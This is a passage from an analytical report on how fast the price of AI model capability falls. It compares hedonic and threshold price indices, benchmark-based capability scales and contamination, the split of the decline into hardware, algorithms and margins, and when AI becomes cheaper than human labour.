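The score level affects the measured rate of decline most, so two studies that track different scores can report very different rates and both be correct. The differences in rate come from separate datasets, so they can't be added up.

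### Following models or following capability

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in its consumer price index with the *matched-model* method, which follows each product's own price over time. For AI, the method compares each model's price this month with its price last month and averages the changes. A new model can't enter the comparison until its second month on sale, so its arrival doesn't move the index.

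AI developers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. Demirer and colleagues found price changes in only 1.8% of weekly observations for closed models, whose parameters are private. Developers usually released a successor at a similar price instead, as Anthropic did when it followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet. A buyer who switched got a better model for about the same money, but a matched-model index, which compares each model's price only with its own earlier prices, would show almost no change.

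A *hedonic* index compares prices at a constant level of quality. The analyst fits a regression to the prices of all the models on sale:

ln(price) = α + β · θ + δₜ + error

Here θ is a model's capability, β is the rise in log price per unit of capability, and δₜ is the effect of month t. The change in δₜ from one month to the next is the change in price for a model of the same capability.

Suppose two models are on sale in January, one with a capability of 0 for $1 and one with a capability of 1 for $3. In February both keep their prices, and a third model with a capability of 2 arrives, also for $3. A matched-model index shows no change. The regression gives a β of 0.66, and the hedonic index falls by 14%. It falls even though the average price on the list goes up, because average capability goes up by more than enough to compensate:

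change in the index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

In the example, that is 0.18 − 0.66 × 0.5 = −0.15.

Zhu applied both methods to 21,024 list prices, mostly from archived web pages, for 3,208 models. The hedonic index uses the roughly 500 models that have a capability estimate. From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model prices fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%, while the hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. As in the example, the average list price rose slightly, by 0.07 a year. The whole decline in the hedonic index therefore came from better models, which contributed 0.58 a year.

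Zhu fits the regression to 13 months at a time and keeps only the change between the last two. The window then moves forward a month, and chaining the monthly changes gives the index. This allows β to vary over time. At the start, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.2 times as much, and by the end it cost about 1.6 times as much. A single regression for the whole period would apply the same premium to both dates. When Zhu ran one on a longer period, from February 2024 to July 2026, the estimated decline was 0.26 a year, with an interval that includes zero.

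The index fell in steps when new models entered. September 2025 accounts for 29% of the total fall and February 2025 for 20%. Zhu attributes 43% of the September step to one cheap model, GPT-5 nano, and 34% of the February step to DeepSeek-R1. Models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.002 in either month.

From January to July 2026, the monthly changes add up to a rise of 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. The rate of 0.51 a year is therefore an average of a steep decline in 2025 and a flat first half of 2026. Starting the series one month later, after the February step, lowers the rate to 0.43. As Zhu says, the series is too short and uneven to support a forecast.

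The index covers list prices, so it would miss any growth in private discounts. It also gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as a popular one. Zhu could test weighting by usage only for 56 models in 2025, using a single regression. Weighting those models by usage raised the rate of decline from 1.94 to 3.07 a year. The subset is too small to correct the main result, but it suggests that the unweighted index may understate the fall in prices for the models people use most.

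### How capability becomes a number

No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu estimates capability from 4,605 scores by 782 models on 64 benchmarks:

logit(score) = a · (θ − d) + error

Each benchmark has a difficulty d and a discrimination a, which is how sharply its scores separate strong models from weak ones. Zhu sets d to 0 and a to 1 for GPQA Diamond. A model with a capability of 0 should therefore score 50% on it, and one with a capability of 1 should score 73%.

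Older and newer models were often tested on different benchmarks. To link them, Zhu uses ten "anchor" benchmarks that have at least ten scores each from before and after July 2024 and still separate recent models. Zhu fits the anchors first and then fits the other benchmarks to the scale the anchors define, so an error in the anchors affects the whole scale.

The capability estimates are uncertain, and the measured rate of decline depends on how an analyst handles that uncertainty. Before seeing the results, Zhu chose to draw 20 plausible values of each model's capability and combine the 20 resulting indices. This method tends to weaken the measured link between capability and price, which makes the decline look slower. Treating the estimates as exact gives a faster decline. A third method, regression calibration, pulls the least certain estimates towards the average for models that entered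 the data in the same month.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct. All six estimates are well above the matched-model rate of 0.07, but the highest is more than twice the lowest.

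### What suspect benchmarks do to the rate

A model whose training data included a benchmark's questions will score higher on it than its other results would predict. Zhu looked for signs of this contamination by checking whether equally capable models from different years scored differently on the same benchmark. Six of the nine anchors with enough data showed such a difference: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and three older tests of common sense and science (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and AI2's ARC). Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between models from different years might too.

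Dropping the six benchmarks barely changes the ranking of models (the rank correlation is 0.998), but it lowers the estimated rate of decline. The rate falls from 0.89 to 0.38 when Zhu treats the estimates as exact, and from 0.75 to 0.35 with regression calibration. With the plausible-values method, the rate falls by only 0.17, and the interval for that reduction includes zero.

A price index depends on the capability gaps between models, so it can change this much even when their ranking stays the same. When all ten anchors are used and the estimates are treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically costs 2.7 times as much. Without the six suspect anchors, it costs only 1.6 times as much. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations on both scales, but that gain has a much lower market value on the second. Demirer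 and colleagues similarly warn that, on the intelligence index they use, a rise from 20 to 21 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 60 to 61.

The four remaining anchors may not be clean either. Zhu had planned a more direct test that compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but only three anchors had enough models from both periods: the mock AIME, WeirdML and METR's time horizons. Zhu flags all three in the appendix but keeps them in the reduced scale, because the test by calendar year was the one used to decide which anchors to drop.

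These doubts also apply to the threshold studies, several of which use GPQA Diamond or the mock AIME. Zhu's results can't show how much contamination affects the rates these studies report, because a threshold study doesn't use the distances between models.

### Tokens or finished tasks

Changes in token prices can overstate or understate how much a buyer saves. Gundlach and colleagues give reasoning models' heavy token use as one reason they found slower declines than Cottier and colleagues did. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell threefold from o4-mini to GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much.

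The choice of unit explains only part of the gap between those two studies. Cottier and colleagues' median rate is almost ten times the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for GPQA Diamond, but when Cottier and colleagues checked the effect of changing the unit, their rates changed by at most a factor of two.

Zhu also tried to build an index per completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. The results don't show whether this index fell.

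| Method | Period | Yearly change in log price per task |
|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | Apr 2025 – Jul 2026 | +0.31 (−0.61 to +1.45) |
| Seven-month windows | Sep 2025 – Jul 2026 | +0.79 (−0.16 to +1.75) |
| Thirteen-month windows | Mar 2026 – Jul 2026 | −0.48 (−1.45 to +0.62) |

The index's main weakness is its token counts. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured them only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. If a provider had shortened a model's reasoning before then, the index wouldn't show it.

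Emberson and Roodman report a 13-fold fall a year, which is faster than any rate within the three intervals. This doesn't refute their result, because they track the lowest cost of reaching a given score, while a hedonic index averages over all the models. Zhu's per-task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) claimed that the price per completed task had "stopped falling". The November version withdraws that claim and lowers the rate of decline in the price per token from 0.73 to 0.51. The August version included one more month, with prices taken from live web pages instead of archived ones, and this change of source produced most of that month's apparent fall. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero.

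### Dates and score levels

Demirer and colleagues found that list prices fell sharply between mid-2023 and early 2024, then their distribution stayed fairly stable while the models improved. The Stanford series includes that early fall, but Zhu's index starts a year after it. An earlier start doesn't always mean a faster rate, though, since Cottier and colleagues found that the declines they measured sped up after January 2024.

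The effects of score level and dates on the measured rate of decline are hard to separate, because data for a newly reached score cover only the early months, when costs tend to fall fastest. Emberson and Roodman found this early drop on average, but it appeared in only three of their five benchmarks, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on their study published by Pplware.

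Costs can fall more slowly on harder problems. Erol and colleagues, whose results Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that the cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting a correct answer, fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of contest problems, but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024. Part of the gap may arise because they count a human expert's fee for problems that models can't solve, and that fee doesn't fall.

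The choice between a threshold and a hedonic index explains little of the gap between Zhu's results and those of Cottier and colleagues. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability, which is close to the threshold method. That price fell 1.6-fold a year (0.46 in logs) for models above the median of January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year (0.84 in logs) for models above the 75th percentile. Both rates are close to Zhu's hedonic rates and far below the slowest series in Cottier and colleagues' study, which fell 9-fold a year.

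The point at which each price series starts probably explains more of the difference. In January 2025, 14 models in Zhu's data were already above the median and seven were above the 75th percentile, so competition may have lowered those prices before the series began. Cottier and colleagues start each series with the first model to reach a score, when it has no competitors at that level.

### Which models count

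The threshold method measures the savings of a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Pplware reports that Emberson and Roodman make this point and add that real users save less because they don't keep switching. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet handled under 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. The average price users paid per token stayed roughly constant because many of them moved to better models, so the rate of decline measured by that average is about zero.

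Keeping only the models that improve on earlier ones can produce a falling trend even when the technology doesn't improve. Suppose that one new model comes out each month, always with the same score, and that its cost is random, equally likely to fall anywhere on a log scale between $1 and $100. Across all the models, cost has no trend. But an analyst who keeps only the models that are cheaper than every earlier one will see a steep fall:

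| Models released so far | Typical cost of the cheapest |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 |
| 12 | $1.43 |
| 24 | $1.20 |

The price of the cheapest model typically falls by a factor of seven over the first 12 releases and by a factor of 1.2 over the next 12. Buyers do save money, because a wider choice includes better bargains, but the saving isn't evidence of technical progress, and the early rate of decline can't continue.

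The same effect may contribute to the threshold result in Zhu's data, where the number of models above the January 2025 median grew from 14 to 268. In the invented market, an increase of that size would lower the cheapest price by about 25%. The actual price fell by about 50% over the 18 months. The invented price range is a guess, so this comparison can't show how much of the real fall came from wider choice.

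The filter that Gundlach and colleagues use to remove dominated models may have a similar effect. It changes the estimate most for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, where it raises the measured yearly decline from 1.2-fold to 4.6-fold. Readers can't tell from the published results how much of that increase comes from the selection itself.

Missing models can also make a trend steeper. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, which analyzes training computation rather than prices, covers only models whose training computation is roughly known. It therefore leaves out OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model at the level of xAI's Grok 3. If o1 needed less computation than Grok 3, including it would remove Grok 3 from the frontier and make the trend at that level less steep. A price series has the same problem if it leaves out the first cheap model to reach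 a score.

Finally, published rates differ because analysts combine the rates for different scores in different ways. In one run of the training analysis, averaging the log rates gave a 44-fold fall a year, while the median was 16-fold. The six rates listed earlier from Cottier and colleagues' study have an ordinary average of 180-fold, because the 900-fold series dominates it, but averaging their logs gives 49-fold.

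### Which way the regression runs

An analyst fitting a line through scattered costs has to decide where the scatter comes from. The usual method minimises errors in cost at a given date, while the reverse method minimises errors in date at a given cost. Deming regression, a compromise between them, allows for errors in both, in a ratio the analyst chooses.

The WeirdML data show how much this matters. They give the lowest cost of reaching each score from 5% to 55% in each month, as a fraction of the cost when a model first reached that score. The same three methods can also be applied to Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with only about a year of data. The compromise fit for Aider weights errors in cost and date differently from the one for WeirdML.

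| Errors assumed in | WeirdML: halving time | WeirdML: fall per year | Aider: halving time | Aider: fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cost | 2.37 months | 33-fold | 2.43 months | 31-fold |
| both | 1.99 months | 65-fold | 1.41 months | 365-fold |
| date | 1.67 months | 146-fold | 1.03 months | 3,200-fold |

For WeirdML, the three methods give similar halving times, but their yearly factors differ more than fourfold. For Aider, the yearly factors differ a hundredfold. The methods disagree only because the points don't all lie on a line. The shortest halving time divided by the longest equals the share of the variation that the line explains, which is 70% for WeirdML and 42% for Aider.

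The first row is the safest choice for predicting the cost at a future date, because release dates are known exactly and most of the scatter is in the costs. The argument for the other rows is that chance affects when a company releases a cheap model. But a rate of 3,200-fold a year, estimated from twelve months of scattered data, mostly reflects the estimation method.

The 5.3-fold and 16-fold estimates from Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA Diamond data also differ because of the direction of the regression. The 16-fold estimate is based on dividing 0.68, the yearly rise in scores at a fixed cost, by 0.57, the rise in scores for each unit of log cost. The result is a fall of 1.19 units of log cost per year, which is 16-fold only if the logarithm is base 10, and would be 3.3-fold with natural logarithms.

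The other published results show which logarithm base fits. Time alone explains 41% of the variation in scores, and time and cost together explain 88%. Cost therefore explains (0.88 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or 80%, of the variation that time leaves unexplained. This share equals the slope for predicting score from log cost multiplied by the slope for predicting log cost from score. The first slope is 0.57, so the second must be 0.80 / 0.57, or 1.40.

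Without the control for cost, scores rose by 1.30 a year, and log cost rose by (1.30 − 0.68) / 0.57, or 1.09 a year. At a fixed score, log cost therefore changed by 1.09 − 1.40 × 1.30, or −0.73 a year. If the logs are base 10, cost fell 5.4-fold a year, nearly the same as the 5.3-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues report for the direct regression. If they are natural logs, it fell only 2.1-fold. The same check on the mock AIME gives a 12.6-fold fall in base 10, close to the reported 11.7-fold.

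The 16-fold figure is therefore the right one to compare with the direct estimate of 5.3-fold. It lies outside that estimate's 90% interval (2.4 to 11.5) because the interval accounts for random variation in the data but not for the choice of which variable to predict.

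## What makes a fixed score cheaper, and will the decline continue?

A fixed score gets cheaper when models need less computation to reach it, when that computation costs less, or when sellers take smaller margins. These factors multiply:

price of a task = operations needed × hardware cost per operation × markup

Their log rates add up to the rate at which the price falls, and any of them can slow while the others continue. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the fall on GPQA Diamond to algorithmic efficiency, which they estimate improves about 3.2-fold a year, though the estimate depends heavily on which models they include.

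### Dividing out margins and hardware

Outsiders can't see what a company spends to run a closed model, so Gundlach and colleagues start from open-weight models. Hosts compete to sell the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the running cost. The researchers take the 4.6-fold yearly fall in price for open-weight models on the GPQA Diamond frontier and multiply it by 0.7 to remove the effect of falling hardware costs, which leaves 3.2-fold (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). They call the remainder algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data and new model designs.

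They estimate the effect of margins by dividing the rate for closed models by the rate for open-weight models. Their tables don't give a rate for closed models alone, so the split below uses the rate for all models. The last three factors in each row multiply to the total.

| Benchmark | Models | Total fall per year | Hardware | Algorithms | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | frontier | 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
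| Mock AIME | frontier | 11.7-fold | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | all | 3.8-fold | 1.4 | 0.85 | 3.1 |
| Mock AIME | all | 7.0-fold | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Without the frontier filter, the result for GPQA Diamond reverses. The open-weight price falls only 1.2-fold a year before the hardware adjustment, and the factor drops to 0.85 after it (0.4 to 1.7). Taken literally, 0.85 means that models needed more computation each year for the same score, but the interval is also compatible with modest progress.

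The unfiltered split isn't credible either. If falling margins had lowered prices 3.1-fold a year, a company selling at cost at the end of the 19 months of data would have been charging about six times its costs at the start.

The margin factor probably includes technical differences between closed and open-weight models. A seller charges the same price per token for science questions as for mathematics, yet the margin factor on the frontier is 1.2 for science and 2.5 for mathematics. Part of the gap may arise because different models are on the two frontiers. Closed models may also have improved faster at mathematics, which this method would count as a shrinking margin.

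The method requires hosts' profit margins on open-weight models to stay constant, but the margins don't have to be thin. If a host always charges twice its costs, its price falls at the same rate as its costs. But if competition cut that multiple from 2 to 1.2 within a year, the price would fall 1.7-fold without any technical progress.

Competition between hosts may also be weaker than the method assumes. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices on his blog, reports that seven providers offered the open-weight Kimi K3 soon after its release in July 2026, and that most charged exactly what its developer, Moonshot, charged. The licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which may limit how far they can undercut it. Kimi K3 came out after Gundlach and colleagues' data end, so this mainly affects anyone who repeats the method on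 newer models.

### Which hardware rate to use

Gundlach and colleagues write that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which makes a given amount of computing 1.43 times cheaper (1/0.7). But their source is titled *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), and a 30% gain in performance per dollar makes computing only 1.3 times cheaper, a 23% fall in cost. Epoch AI's introduction to the database behind these figures also describes leading chips as 30% more cost-effective each year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the rate as about 1.3-fold.

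Dividing by 1.3 raises the estimate of algorithmic efficiency from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold on GPQA Diamond (1.7 to 7.4) and from 3.3-fold to 3.6-fold on the mock AIME (1.5 to 8.7).

Newer data support the rate that Gundlach and colleagues used. Epoch AI estimates that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%). The unadjusted figure of 45% is the better one to compare with token prices, and dividing by 1.45 again gives 3.2-fold.

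Chip performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that a dollar bought 2.4 times as much performance in late 2025 as in spring 2024, a gain of 1.8 times per year. Dividing the annual price decline by 1.8 would leave only a 2.6-fold annual gain for algorithms. But hosts also kept using their older chips, so the gains from new chips may have taken longer to reach token prices.

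Peak computing speed is also an imperfect measure of what a host gets from a chip. To write text, a chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read them, often limits its speed. In Nvidia's best data-centre chips, computing speed per unit of memory bandwidth rose 30.2% a year, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). If that trend holds for the chips sold since 2023, bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 11% a year, and the estimate for algorithms rises to 4.1-fold.

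The estimates range from 2.6-fold to 4.1-fold and all lie inside the original interval, so the choice of hardware rate matters less than sampling error or the frontier filter.

Some savings fall outside both the hardware rate and the usual idea of a better algorithm. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold. They list cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip among the other causes. Fuller use of chips would fall within the remainder that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithmic progress.

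### Other estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Most other estimates concern the computation needed to train a model, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of using one.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | use, GPQA Diamond | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | use, energy | 2023–2025 | about 1.8-fold |
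| Hernandez and Brown | training, image classification | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | training, without distilled models | up to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| *Catch-up algorithmic progress* | training, including distilled models | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) is the closest comparison, because it also concerns the use of models. Gundlach and colleagues cite its 3.1-fold gain, with hardware held fixed, as similar to their own result. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, which works out to about 1.8-fold a year if the period is two years.

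Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and relate it to training computation:

capability = k · ln(computation) + b

Here k is the gain from more computation, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training method and differ mainly in computation. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

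The result is very sensitive to k, because if extra computation helps less, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 family alone gives a 4-fold yearly fall, while Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Gundlach and colleagues note that a model's size, and so its running cost per token, is roughly proportional to the square root of its training computation. By this rule, a 6-fold saving in training computation would make each token about 2.4 times cheaper to produce, not far from the direct estimate of 3.2 times. The rule fails when a developer trains a small model for unusually long to make it cheaper to use, or when a model reasons at greater length.

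MIRI's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* finds a much faster fall. It applies the threshold method to training computation, using scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. The median yearly fall across scores is 16-fold, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. For the next year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

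The post's rates for individual scores range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, with the highest based on six models released within seven months. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that such a wide range makes the method unreliable. He also argued that later models are more likely to suit the benchmarks and to use long reasoning, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Even so, he predicted that the training computation needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, and agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress.

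*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that Gundlach and colleagues' 3-fold rate nearly matches an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the required computation halves every eight months. But Epoch AI's estimate is for training, so the two don't directly confirm each other. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change training estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

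### How small and sparse models save money

A standard language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model a tenth of the size needs about a tenth of the computation. Distillation makes small models more accurate for their size. A developer has a large model answer many questions, often with its working shown, and trains a small model to produce similar answers. The small model then learns from clean, relevant examples instead of only from messier internet text. The developer pays for the large model's answers once and saves money every time someone uses the small one.

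Distillation depends on a large model that can already do the task. It can therefore make an existing capability cheaper very quickly, but it would be less useful if developers stopped building more capable large models.

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only part of its network for each token. Much of the network consists of sections called experts, and a small component, the router, selects a few of them each time. Qwen3 Next 80B A3B has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. Cost falls by less than computation does, because the hardware must still hold all 80 billion parameters in memory.

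Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models in November 2025, mixture-of-experts models made up much of the GPQA Diamond frontier at medium and high cost. Ordinary "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, were cheaper at the lowest accuracies but levelled off at about 60% correct. They suggest dense models are cheaper at the low end because very small experts stop being useful and routing adds overhead. They don't attribute the whole difference between the two types to design, because mixture-of-experts models are often newer and may have better training.

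### List prices are not costs

Price studies can count a seller's pricing decision as technical progress. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped rewrite the software that runs its models and reduced serving costs by 20%. A 20% saving explains a 1.25-fold fall in price, but the price fell fivefold. The rest came from a lower margin or from savings that OpenAI's account didn't cover. Roodman and Bye's example of a 725-fold fall ends with this model, so their result could change fivefold depending on whether it uses the price before or after the cut.

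Introductory discounts cause a similar problem. Google set introductory prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and scheduled them to double on 1 December 2026. The scheduled doubling is not evidence of how much computation the models need. A matched-model index would show the increase, but a threshold series would keep the discounted price, as would Gundlach and colleagues' data, which leave out price increases.

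A list price can also stay the same while the cost of a task changes. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same regular token price as Sonnet 4.6, with a one-third discount until 31 August 2026, but the new model divides text into tokens differently. Willison found that an English document took 1.42 times as many tokens as before, while the count for a Mandarin version barely changed. At the discounted price, that English text costs about 5% less to process than it did with Sonnet 4.6, and at the regular price it costs 42% more.

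Some buyers get a lower price in exchange for their data. Meta charged $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output for Muse Spark 1.2, but only $0.10 and $0.20 if customers let it use their data to improve its products. An analyst who recorded the lower prices would report a 12-fold saving on input and a 21-fold saving on output, even though the model was the same.

Sellers also appear to match each other's prices. By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all charging $0.10 and $0.50 for short prompts to their smallest models. The three companies are unlikely to have had the same costs.

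### Which parts can support a forecast

Of the causes of the decline, hardware has the steadiest long-term record. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its 2016 P100. That is a gain of roughly 49% a year over nine years, the same as the average since 2023. This rate is reasonable for forecasting five or more years ahead, but any single year could easily fall in a flat period or a jump between chip generations.

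Shrinking profit margins can't justify a long-term forecast of falling prices. If a price is four times the cost, competition can reduce it fourfold only once, and the seller can raise it again later. Nvidia's margin is part of the hardware price, so lower chip margins could speed up the decline for a while without any technical progress.

Algorithmic efficiency probably contributes most to the decline, but its future rate of improvement is the least certain. Algorithms have improved for long periods before. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. They also cite software for mixed-integer optimisation problems, such as scheduling, that doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware. The head of a company that sold such software designed that test, so it may overstate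 the gain.

Both rates are well below 3.2-fold a year. Some of the recent gain also comes from changes that developers can't keep repeating, such as the switch from dense to mixture-of-experts models, so forecasters should allow for a slower rate after the next few years. The table shows how much a slower rate would affect the future cost of a task that costs $1 today.

| Assumption | Fall per year | Cost after three years |
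|---|---|---|
| Hardware gains only | 1.45-fold | 33 cents |
| Hardware, with algorithms at 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 6.5 cents |
| Hardware, with algorithms at 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold | 1 cent |
| Recent total for the mock AIME frontier | 11.7-fold | 0.06 cents |

A cost between 1 and 6.5 cents is easier to defend than 0.06 cents. The 0.06-cent figure assumes that the 2.5-fold yearly fall attributed to margins continues for three years. If that fall came from margins, markups would have to shrink more than 15-fold over that period.

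## Which component matters for forecasting deployment?

Until a system can do a job well enough, a deployment forecast depends on when one will. After that, it depends on the cost of a usable result, of which the model's fee may be only a small part. Researchers disagree about whether leading AI agents cost too much to replace people when they first appear. The evidence suggests that poor quality and the need to check the work are more common obstacles than high fees, and that high fees usually delay deployment by a year or two at most.

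### When a system is cheaper than a person

Suppose a person charges H for a job. A system charges c for an attempt and produces an acceptable result with probability p, and checking each attempt costs v. If the buyer keeps trying until a result passes, the expected number of attempts N satisfies:

N = 1 + (1 − p) · N

The buyer always pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start. Solving for N gives 1/p, so the expected cost without checking is c/p, the cost-of-pass. With checking, the system is cheaper than the person when:

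(c + v) / p < H

Many buyers would instead try the system once and pay a person to redo the job if it failed. That costs c + v + (1 − p) · H on average, which is less than H when c + v < p · H. This is the same condition, so the break-even point doesn't depend on who handles the failures. The condition is easier to meet if a person can repair a failed attempt for less than the cost of redoing the job. METR notes that the cost measure in GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, includes expert review and rework.

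Suppose the person charges $100, checking costs $25, and the system charges $3 an attempt and succeeds half the time.

| Case | Cost of an accepted result |
|---|---|
| Starting point | $56 |
| The system's fee falls tenfold | $51 |
| The success rate rises to 80% | $35 |
| The cost of checking halves | $31 |
| Checking costs $60 instead of $25 | $126 |

A tenfold fall in the fee saves $5, while better reliability saves $21. In the last case, no price cut would be enough, because even a free system has to succeed with a probability above v/H, which is 60% when checking costs $60.

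Checks also miss some mistakes. If the check in the first case passes one in 10 bad results, about one in 11 accepted results is wrong. If each mistake costs the buyer $1,000, that adds about $91 to the average cost of an accepted result, and the person is cheaper again, assuming the person doesn't make the same mistakes.

### When retrying doesn't help

The cost-of-pass is meaningful only if the buyer can recognise a success. Erol and colleagues told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA Diamond its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best combination of a non-guessing model and a human expert. About a quarter of the random answers are right, but a buyer can't tell which ones.

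A buyer who can't check answers can ask several times and take the most common answer. Erol and colleagues tried this with three and four votes, and it didn't lower the cost of a correct answer on any of their six benchmarks. In a study of repeated sampling that METR quotes, Brown and colleagues found that without an automatic check, voting and scoring by another model stop improving beyond several hundred samples.

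Retries also help less when errors are correlated, meaning that a system that fails a task once will probably fail it again. For example, three systems with the same 50% benchmark score can benefit differently from retries. The first has a 50% chance of success on every task and needs two attempts on average. The second succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, and needs 5.6 attempts on average. The third always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, so retrying doesn't help.

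A failure is therefore evidence that the system can't solve the task. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of attempts at half of all tasks and can't solve the other half. The first attempt at a task succeeds 45% of the time, but a second attempt after a failure succeeds only 8% of the time. After one failure, the buyer should often hand the job to a person.

Erol and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calculating the cost-of-pass separately for each question. But they ran each model only eight times per question. A model that solves a question 5% of the time would fail all eight runs about two-thirds of the time, and the question would then count as impossible for that model.

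### How much of the saving comes from cheaper models?

Erol and colleagues' frontier includes a human expert, whose fee they estimate from typical pay and working time. An AIME problem, for example, takes 12 minutes, which comes to $20 at the top rate of $100 an hour. The yearly declines mentioned earlier, 24.5-fold on MATH 500 and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, correspond to halving times of 2.6 and 7.1 months for models released between May 2024 and February 2025.

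A buyer's total bill fell more slowly than that, because Erol and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor:

cost = a · e^(−bt) + floor

The halving times describe only the part above the floor. A buyer still has to pay for the problems that no model can solve.

The earlier AIME averages were $2.03 a problem with o3-mini and an expert and $14.01 with GPT-4o and an expert, and almost all of that money goes to problems the model fails to solve. The exam has 30 problems, so three expert answers at $20 each would add $2.00 to the first average and leave three cents for the model. By the same arithmetic, the second average implies 21 expert answers and one cent for the model. The saving therefore came from o3-mini solving 18 more problems. Making o3-mini free would lower its average by three cents, while solving one more problem would lower it by about 67 cents.

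Erol and colleagues also tested 16 customer-service tasks from Tau-bench, which are closer to paid work. They estimated that a human agent costs $2.06 a task. The best mix of models and people cost $1.22 a task in May 2024 and $0.73 by the end of January 2025, which means the cost roughly halved each year. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 16 tasks.

Local wages also affect the comparison. Erol and colleagues estimate that an expert's fee for an AIME problem is at most $4.55 at Indian rates, so the same system would have to be more than four times cheaper to replace an expert there. None of these results include the cost of checking the model's work.

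### How long a buyer has to wait

If a system can do a job but charges too much, the waiting time follows from the rate at which its cost falls. Suppose the job first costs C₀ and the cost is divided by g every year. After t years it is C₀ / gᵗ. Setting this equal to an affordable cost B and solving for t gives:

waiting time = ln(C₀ / B) / ln(g)

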